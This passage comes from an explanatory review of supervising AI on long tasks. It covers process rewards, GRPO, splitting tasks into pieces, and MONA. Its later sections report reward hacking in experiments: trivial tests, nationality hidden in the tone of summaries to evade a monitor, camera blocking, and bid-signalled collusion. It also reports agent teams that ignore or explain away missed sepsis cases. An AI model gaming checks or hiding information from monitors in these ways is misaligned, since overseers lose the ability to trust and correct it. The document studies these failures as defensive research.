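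Some methods try to improve the labels or avoid the repeated sampling. *Dyve* (2025) uses a second language model to check the errors that sampling finds. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on final answers, then marks a step as wrong if the scorer's confidence drops sharply after it. *LeanPRM* checks steps with the proof checker Lean and uses the results to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language.

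Step scores from sampled continuations or changes in confidence depend on the final answer. They can show a trainer which steps led to success, but not whether the standard for success was wrong. They make training more efficient, but they don't make it easier to supervise work whose result nobody can check. A human label or a proof check adds a separate judgement of the step itself, which can help with both training and supervision.

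Process reward models also have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on problems harder than those in the usual training sets, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better.

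### When final scores are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, final scores are not much less useful than step scores on a long task. Suppose a trainer has a fixed record of past attempts, each with only a total score, which is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. The trainer can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, just as a shopper could work out the price of milk from a pile of receipts that list the items but show only the total. The trainer can then use the estimated step rewards in any method designed for process supervision.

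With these estimates, the error in predicting how well a model will do is, leaving out constants, at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward rules under consideration and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the horizon requires at most eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee, which is a large increase but far better than exponential growth.

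$C$ measures coverage, or how well the record covers the situations and actions that matter for a good model. For each combination of situation and action, divide how often it occurs in a good model's attempts by how often it occurs in the record. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If a combination occurs in 80% of a good model's attempts but only 8% of those in the record, its ratio is 10. If the record never contains a combination that a good model uses, $C$ is infinite, because the record can't show how that action turns out.

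An example task has 20 steps with two options at each, and the first option is always right. The record comes from a model that chooses at random.

1. Suppose each right choice earns a point, whatever the other choices were. The only thing that matters about the situation is which step it is. Each right choice appears in half of the attempts, so $C$ is 2. Only about one attempt in a million gets all 20 right, but the trainer doesn't need to see one.
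2. Now suppose the attempt earns a point only if all 20 choices are right. The value of the last choice depends on whether the other 19 were right. A good model always reaches the last step without a mistake and makes the right choice there, while the random model does so about once in a million attempts. $C$ is therefore about a million, and it doubles with every further step.

The second case is like the arithmetic chains, for which Motwani and colleagues proved that training from scratch on final answers alone takes exponentially many attempts. The two proofs are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume that the record already covers the important situations, while Motwani and colleagues count the attempts needed to reach them. A curriculum or a set of expert examples can provide the missing coverage.

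The favourable case may be rare for language models. When a model writes one token at a time, its situation is all the text so far, and hardly any two attempts have the same text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting, covering individual steps is essentially as hard as covering whole attempts. The result applies better to a Sudoku puzzle, where only the current board matters, than to an agent with a growing log.

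Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study models that gather their own data as they learn. Under a similar coverage condition, their guarantee for final scores is worse than the one for step scores by a factor of only about $H$. But they also construct problems in which the gap is exponential in $d$, the number of quantities that determine the reward. Doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the number of attempts required by the guarantee for step scores, but roughly squares the minimum number needed with final scores. These problems have only two steps, so learning from final scores can take far more attempts even on a very short task, if the rewards for the steps combine in a way that hides what each one contributed.

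Jia and colleagues also prove that one common way of turning outcomes into step rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Math-Shepherd and similar methods reward a step by the chance of success after it, but it is safer to reward the change in that chance. Suppose a model can go left, where it succeeds 90% of the time whatever it does next, or right, where one action always succeeds and the other always fails. The model used for sampling goes each way equally often and, after going right, picks the successful action only 30% of the time, so it succeeds 60% of the time overall.

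| Route | Chance of success after each step | Sum | Change in the chance at each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then anything | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.3, 0 | 0.3 |
| Right, then the good action | 0.3, 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3, +0.7 | 0.4 |

Going right and taking the good action is best, because it always succeeds. Adding up the chance of success at each step favours going left, since that route looks promising for longer, but adding up the changes in that chance correctly favours going right, because they always sum to the final chance minus the starting one.

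### The step credit already in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that under mild assumptions GRPO assigns credit to steps whenever several attempts begin in the same way, even though it gives every token in an attempt the same number.

In their example, six attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.42. The third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Relative to the average, they get +0.58, −0.42 and −0.42, so the shared opening gets −0.25 in total. This has the same effect as having a grader score the opening 0.33, the average of the three attempts that contain it, and comparing that with 0.42.

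This also shows a flaw in standard GRPO. Training makes that opening less likely even though the best of the six attempts starts with it, and the penalty counts three times because three attempts share the opening. Sullivan and Koller's correction divides the reward or penalty on each piece of text by the number of attempts that share it. With two small models, the correction outperformed standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks.

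Sullivan and Koller found shared text in 99.8% of groups of six attempts, though a group counts if just two attempts start with the same word. Long agent runs probably benefit less from this overlap. Once the agents make different choices or get different results from their tools, the attempts share no more text, and every later step gets only the final score. One remedy is to start several attempts from the same point partway through a task, and Sullivan and Koller cite methods that do this with tree search.

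### Step scores for agents

Step scores are difficult to carry over from mathematics to agents because it is often unclear whether an action was right. For example, a web search that finds nothing may still have been sensible to try. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that trainers have to estimate whether an action was right from the eventual outcome. They therefore have to wait for that outcome, which step scores were supposed to make unnecessary.

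The transfer is easier in fields that have written standards. *G3PO* (2026) describes Med-PRM, which scores medical reasoning against clinical guidelines, and *BioPRM* (2026) checks each step of a laboratory protocol for consistency. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with systems that look up documents to answer questions, the scorer has to check both that a step follows logically and that the retrieved passages support it. Each step takes more work to check than a line of algebra, even if there are no more steps.

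Process supervision can require more expertise from an overseer than outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues point out that someone can reward a computer chip design for its low power use and small area without knowing how to design chips, but needs detailed expertise to judge the individual design decisions. They also see a safety benefit in approving actions before their results are known, since a model then gains less by tampering with how the results are measured.

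### Getting more from a few expert judgements

Some work is hard to grade even as a whole. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) study tasks where an expert can judge outputs well, but can't judge as many as reinforcement learning requires. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI safety research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert, and gave feedback on whole outputs of about 1,000 words rather than on individual steps.

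Their method puts a cheaper grader between the expert and the model:

1. The expert writes detailed comments on a sample of outputs.
2. A weaker model learns from those comments to grade as the expert would.
3. The model in training practises against this substitute grader.
4. The expert comments on a fresh sample, the substitute learns from it, and training continues.

The fresh comments are necessary because the model learns to do whatever raises the substitute's scores. After a few hundred updates against an untrained substitute, those scores were still rising while the expert's were falling.

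Direct training on the expert's scores took roughly 100,000 graded outputs. For the experiment plans, the new method achieved the same improvement with a tenth as many. For the stories, it needed a third as many to achieve the same improvement, or a twentieth as many to achieve about 80% of it. If a human expert needed ten minutes per output, grading 100,000 outputs would take about eight years of full-time work, and grading 10,000 would take about ten months.

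A substitute that learned only from the expert's numerical scores became unreliable within 200 updates each time. One that learned from the written comments without the scores did as well as one that had both. A comment can explain which part of a story failed and why, so it provides some of the information that step labels would.

A cheaper version of the method puts the expert's guidance into the substitute's instructions instead of retraining the substitute. This recovered only about 35% of the improvement, and the expert spent most of their time choosing between sets of instructions and checking whether the model had started to exploit the grader. Experts may therefore spend much of their effort in such training on evaluation, even when the outputs are short.

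Nobody carried out the planned experiments, so the study measures how well a model can learn to satisfy an expert. It doesn't show whether the expert was right about which plans would work, and finding out could take months for a real research project.

### When the same scores train and evaluate

If the substitute grader had also been used for the final evaluation, the training would have looked like a steady success. Chen and colleagues warn of this danger when training and evaluation use the same definition of progress, and it is the main risk of relying on step scores.

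A made-up example shows how far scores can diverge from the quality of the work. Suppose 60 out of 100 attempts are sound, 5 contain a flaw that the step scorer can't detect, and the scorer rejects the other 35. Suppose also the flawed attempts get slightly higher scores, so each round of training makes them 10% more common relative to the sound ones. Once training has eliminated the attempts that the scorer rejects, the scorer approves every attempt from then on. But the share of attempts that are sound falls to 82% after 10 rounds and 9% after 50.

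Using a different scorer for the evaluation helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the training scorer. Two models trained on the same step labels may well share mistakes, and so may two groups of people given the same instructions. Uesato's team used the same definition of a major mistake to collect training labels and to measure faulty reasoning, so both would have missed any kind of error the definition left out. But they could also compare the final answers with the answer key, which didn't depend on anyone's view of the steps. In Ye and Benton's study, the expert that wrote the feedback also judged the results, so there was no independent check.

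An independent check on the step scores takes seconds for a mathematics problem but may take a year for a year-long project. By then, the developer may have trained several more models on the same scores.

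## Splitting a long task into short ones that people can check

When the result of a project arrives too late to train on, a developer can try to do without it. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was then building an AI research assistant, argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They note that people already trust some work before seeing how it turns out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems that people can trust for the same kind of reason.

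Such systems could take on tasks whose outcomes are unavailable, such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades or choosing a government policy. Training on outcomes favours tasks with quick results, so AI might become very persuasive in short conversations while making little progress on long-term planning. Like Uesato's team, Stuhlmüller and Byun also see a safety benefit, because a system gains nothing by tampering with a sensor or otherwise gaming an outcome measure that nobody trains on. A model could still learn to game the judging by producing steps that merely look good.

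The proposal depends on reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks". One of their examples is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person:

1. State the question precisely, including the kind of supplement and the benefit the person hopes for.
2. Search for studies.
3. For each study, ask whether the participants resembled this person, whether it was a randomised trial and whether the risk of bias is acceptable.
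4. Discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest.

Someone can judge whether a trial was randomised without knowing the final answer or waiting to see whether the supplements work. People can't check the parts of many AI systems separately in this way. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, contains a network that appears to model the game. Its developers trained this network together with the others to earn the most reward, so its output doesn't have to describe anything a person would recognise, and nobody can mark it right or wrong by itself.

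Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to abandon designs with meaningful parts, because training all the parts together almost always raises the final score. This training also gradually destroys the meaning of each part. A commenter on their essay doubted that such designs are safer, since a process with thousands of human-written parts may be harder to predict than a system trained for one known outcome.

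### Summarising books in pieces

OpenAI had tested this kind of splitting a year earlier. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. These are the typical sizes, with the number of tasks in the third row calculated from the others:

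| Level | Tasks per book | Text to summarise | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Groups of passages | About 20 | 10–13 summaries | 192 tokens |
| Larger sections | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | The remaining summaries | 384 tokens |

The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, as many as would fit, so that it knew the story so far.

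Labellers supervised one task at a time. They first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. A reward model learned to predict their preferences, and the summarising model was trained on its scores. At every level, labellers judged a summary only against the text it was made from, so someone judging the final summary saw a few section summaries, not the book. Each task was also a separate training episode, so a bad summary of the whole book did not lower the reward for any passage summary.

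### What the split saved

A labeller took over 12 hours on average to read a book and at least another hour to summarise it, which is more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. Labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. In the time it took to collect 100,000 labels, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

The method saves time because people label a sample of the tasks rather than a complete book. The tasks are all alike, so a single model can learn from labels on any of them. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. But checking every passage of one book, at four minutes each, would take about 13 hours, as long as reading the book.

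The tree does let a reader quickly check a single claim in a finished summary by following it down through the levels to the passage it came from. With the sizes in the table, that means reading at most about 5,000 tokens, or 4% of a 120,000-token book. This method doesn't help the reader find events that the summary should have mentioned but didn't.

The experiment supports the idea of a common cause. The task was long because of the amount of text, and splitting it shortened both the path from a piece of work to its reward and the labeller's job. Wu and colleagues believed that training directly on whole books would have been infeasible, partly because the model would have had to learn which parts of a very long text had affected its score. They didn't try it, so nobody knows how much computation the split saved. The savings in training and oversight also overlap, because the labels were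 the training signal. Each hour saved on labelling reduced the cost of both, and would have done so whatever had made the labelling slow.

### What went missing between the pieces

To measure quality, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores, but the model's average was well below the human one. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. Mistakes carried over from each level to the next, where the labellers had to treat them as fact.

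Many mistakes happened because the model saw too little of the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Models also confused characters and dwelt on unimportant events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

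Showing the model more of the text would prevent some of these mistakes, but details that matter only in combination are a harder problem. Growing resentment between two characters may consist of dozens of small moments, each too minor to include in a summary. If a detail looks important and each of four rounds of summarising keeps it 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of reaching the final summary. For a detail that looks minor and is kept 30% of the time, the chance is under 1%. The final summary can therefore omit the book's main theme even if every summary is a fair account of the text it was made from.

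### Long documents since 2021

Models can now read a whole book without the tree. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 received the full text of books, which could take close to 600,000 tokens. For even longer texts, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had the model write its own code to split the text and call itself on the pieces. This worked on inputs more than ten times the size of the model's context window, at a cost comparable to that of other methods. But in *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce those results, letting the calls make further calls led to redundant work and much higher costs.

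In these systems, splitting helps the model do the work, but no person judges the pieces, and checking the result is still difficult. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in summaries of novels, reports that larger context windows have not eliminated invented details and that detecting them requires comparing distant chapters. To get reliable reference summaries of Chinese novels, *LongNovel* also split the books into chapter-sized units. One person summarised each unit and two others corrected the summary.

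A book's length is therefore much less of an obstacle to the model than it was in 2021, but a person who wants to check the whole summary still has to read for 12 hours. Splitting the task made both summarizing and checking easier, while longer context windows have helped mainly with summarizing.

### Whether any project can be split

A project is harder to split than a book, whose text already exists in order, because someone has to decide what the pieces are before doing the work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that this obstacle is temporary. Once models can do tasks of a certain length, a coordinating model should be able to split a project of any length into tasks of that length. The commenter guesses that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

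Models passed eight hours on METR's measure some time ago. But METR doesn't count easily divided work as one long task, so its figures can't show how many real projects a coordinator could split into short tasks.

The coordinator also has to know whether each piece is sound. If a month's work consists of 20 day-long pieces and each is sound 95% of the time, all 20 will be sound only 36% of the time. If the coordinator catches and repairs nine out of ten faulty pieces, that rises to 90%. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* gives a reason to doubt that the coordinator could catch that many. An eight-hour programming task probably already involves a good deal of design taste, which is hard to score, so day-long pieces may still be hard to judge.

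*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts), written by one of the creators of Google Docs, objects that a project never divides cleanly into pieces. It says that an engineer who finishes one part of a program also understands the problem a little better, and twenty such insights may lead the engineer to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody puts the insights together.

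The author also founded Scalyr, a company whose software searched huge volumes of data by spreading each job across thousands of servers and combining the results in a fraction of a second. A seemingly minor code change could slow the whole system down, and someone who reviewed that change by itself might have found nothing wrong with it. But dozens of engineers built Scalyr over ten years, so they must have divided the work somehow. The example is therefore stronger evidence against splitting work among agents that forget what they learn than against splitting work in general.

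How well splitting works also depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and the same amount of computation. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when team members worked independently and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the benefit of adding agents shrinks as they spend more effort on coordination.

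These results are evidence against long tasks meeting the requirement that Stuhlmüller and Byun set. A task has a long horizon when it involves many dependent decisions, and the more those decisions depend on one another, the less sense each piece makes alone.

### Agents that share a task

Splitting a task can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating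 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to favour one goal over the other.

The teams favoured saving money more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between one and five points with two less capable models. In another job, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's general ability doesn't predict how much worse it will do in a team.

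To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the agents' logs. Teams were less likely to run the complete sepsis program on the synthetic patient records supplied for training, so they often didn't see that it was missing cases. When an agent did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In people, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap in news recommendations, and the 16% could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the gaps.

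Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles without misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
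| Team with both document and lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder allowed to change any part of the program. The safety document was the manager's written statement of what the whole system had to achieve, and it seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Using both worked most reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. All the models were versions of Claude, so other models may respond differently.

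A long horizon and slow feedback can't explain the teams' results, because one agent could do either job alone, and any team member could have run the sepsis program on the training records and seen the missed cases. The teams had trouble because the work was divided into pieces that could each look fine while the complete program failed patients. The labellers in the book experiment had a similar problem, since a summary could match the text it was written from and still be wrong about the book. A safety lead can test the sepsis program by running it, but would have to read the book to check its summary.

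## Rewarding each step by an overseer's approval: the MONA experiments

A developer can also leave a long task whole and shorten only what the model learns from. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The model still takes many steps in a row, but training adjusts each step using only its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, not what actually happens later.

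MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer would not want. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when a model covers a camera and then does something the camera would have stopped. Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones and a long sequence can lead to situations that people have never seen. They designed MONA to work even if the overseer can't recognise the hack.

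### The two objectives

At step $i$, the two methods train the model to choose the action $a_i$ that makes these quantities as large as possible:

$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

- $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, and $T$ is the last step of the task.
- $r(s_i,a_i)$ is the reward for taking action $a_i$ in that situation.
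- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the rest of the attempt could go.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
- $r^I$ is the immediate reward, often zero until the task is finished.
- $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

MONA replaces the sum of rewards over later steps with the overseer's estimate, $r^A$. The handwritten-digit experiment also dropped later rewards at its shortest horizon, which did no harm because each digit was unrelated to the next. In most long tasks, early actions affect later ones, and under MONA the model can learn about those effects only from $r^A$.

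A method that scores every step is not MONA if it trains on the sum of the scores, because a later score can then reward an earlier step. David Lindner, one of the researchers, says in an interview by Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that "process supervision" once meant something very close to MONA for some people, but now usually means step scores that the trainer adds up.

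### A cheat that takes two steps

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests it passes. With made-up numbers, the model's options look like this:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Program's score on those tests | 0.6 | 1.0 |
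| Total | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training with $\gamma = 1$ compares the totals, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests, which make the next step easy. MONA compares only the first step's rewards, 0.9 and 0.7, when training that step, so the model learns to write thorough tests. At the second step, it learns to write the best program it can for those tests. The model earns a lower total reward than under ordinary training, but thorough tests check its program.

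The overseer only has to score trivial tests slightly lower than other tests, even if it can't predict that they lead to a cheat. If it scored both kinds 0.9, MONA wouldn't push the model toward either, and the result would depend on the model's existing tendencies. If it scored trivial tests higher, MONA would train the model to write them.

Filan questions this point because trivial tests can be correct. Lindner replies that preparations for a cheat usually look odd, so even an imperfect overseer will tend to score them lower.

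### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards in each setting, so they differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

The first setting was the programming task from the example. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the overseer was a fixed copy of it that checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model was already so good at such problems that training would have had little room to improve it, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer". They also deducted points for long programs.

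After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training cheated consistently. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it learned to return a constant. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It scored lower than the other model on the tests each had written, but higher on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The pattern held across ten repetitions of each method.

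MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, though the deduction for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are generally easier to find and fix than multi-step ones.

In the second setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The overseer, another fixed copy, deducted points from any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was

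$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored well above that, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the overseer almost never found anything to penalise. The researchers confirmed the cheating by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

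The cheating model had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote favourably about her debts. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Either summary might look reasonable on its own. The model hid nationality even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it instead of penalising it, so the penalty doesn't explain the concealment. The model probably hid nationality because it already tended not to mention it before this training.

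The third setting was a longer task in a much simpler world. An agent on a four-by-four grid has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Using all 50 steps loses only half a point, so a second box always earns more than the extra steps lose. The researchers calculated how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position, and used that as the overseer's approval.

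The ordinarily trained agent learned to block the camera, and the agent trained with MONA did not. MONA can also remove the cheat after an agent has learned it. An agent that already blocked the camera every time unlearned the habit under MONA in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked when learning. Looking further ahead made cheating more likely but helped the agent finish the task when the approval was unreliable. With no approval, it had to look several steps ahead to solve the task. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could safely look further ahead. The safe number of steps therefore depends on how long the cheat takes, which a developer usually won't know.

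A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, in one case using an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal which of them should win. But they always went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

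### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could judge a step more accurately by finding out what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting the copy decide on the loan, and using the result as the approval. The model learned to cheat again by writing summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable decision, so nationality once more determined who got a loan.

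For this reason, MONA requires the overseer to approve a step because it seems like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out. This rules out step labels based on sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's. The researchers list other sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone.
2. The overseer judges how useful the step is if the model carries on, without seeing what the model does next.
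3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and uses the score.
5. The model finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer judges the result.

Playing out the real task and using its score would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

A better forecaster can make the approval less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. An overseer relying on their forecast would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Filan observes that MONA is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee that a step will lead to high reward, or if the overseer foresees both the reward and the cheat behind it. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the reward but not the cheat.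 Lindner agrees, but thinks this case is less likely than the other two when a person simply thinks a plan through.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the camera experiment, the overseer's approval was based on a perfect solution to the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested an overseer that learned from examples instead. One simple model estimated the chance that an action belonged to an intended attempt, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a cheating one, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The first two rows below come from results Google DeepMind released for a neural-network version of the experiment, and the third is Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

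| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent never cheated but usually failed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat. The result does suggest that MONA's performance depends heavily on the quality of the overseer, even on a 16-square grid.

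### What happens to the two costs

MONA removes one of the main reasons that training on long tasks takes so much compute. Each step is its own episode, so luck in the other steps no longer adds noise to its score, however long the task is. The model can also learn from the first step before the task ends.

Lindner says that in some experiments MONA also helped the model explore. Once the model had learned good first steps, it started later attempts at the second step from better positions. But he doubts that MONA is cheaper overall, because producing the approval probably costs more than the simpler training saves. The researchers did not measure either the cost or the saving.

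Suppose an attempt at a long task lasts 12 hours and contains 720 actions. If a person spends a minute judging each action, overseeing one attempt takes 12 hours, and overseeing a batch of 256 attempts takes more than 3,000 hours. If the person judges the agent's approach once an hour and spends ten minutes each time, an attempt takes two hours to oversee and a batch takes about 500. People couldn't oversee hundreds of batches either way, so a model would have to give most of the approval, and people would have to check that model's judgement.

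Longer steps reduce the overseer's work but give the model more room to cheat within each one. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people can't recover. Farquhar and colleagues add that the step must be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Very capable models might need quite short steps, so oversight would take more work even if the task stayed the same length.

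MONA therefore partly separates training cost from oversight difficulty. It shortens the horizon for training, but an overseer still has to predict where each step will lead, which is the hard part of oversight on a task with slow feedback. None of the experiments measured how hard this prediction is for people, since language models and a calculation did all the overseeing.

### What the overseer can't foresee

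The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had criticised this idea before it was called MONA. He asked in the comments on *MONA*, a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, whether it was the same idea, and one of the researchers confirmed that it was. Byrnes accepts that the method would stop training from rewarding a model for gaining power in ways its overseer hadn't noticed. His main objection is that a capable system trained this way might be unable to do anything important.

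Part of Byrnes's argument is that an overseer may lack the context to judge a step. Suppose an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be exactly the right question, but an overseer can't tell without understanding the design. Because the model learns only from approval, the overseer has to prefer this question to thousands of others that look just as reasonable but wouldn't help. Byrnes thinks this could require the overseer to redo much of the project.

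He expects particular trouble when a model needs to find something out. If it asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't tell whether it is unsure. Training would then favour requests that look informative to the overseer over those that would fill a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that learns from outcomes doesn't have this problem, because a useful purchase improves the result whether or not anyone understood the reason for it.

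Byrnes also thinks a model trained on approval would miss good actions that people can't understand in advance. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to many experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

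Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it seems. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators began to see its point. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people after they look about ten moves ahead, in a game that lasts around 200. Lindner replies more broadly that judging an idea is easier than having it. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he wouldn't have thought of it himself, and he expects a model trained on such judgements could become much better at research than its overseers.

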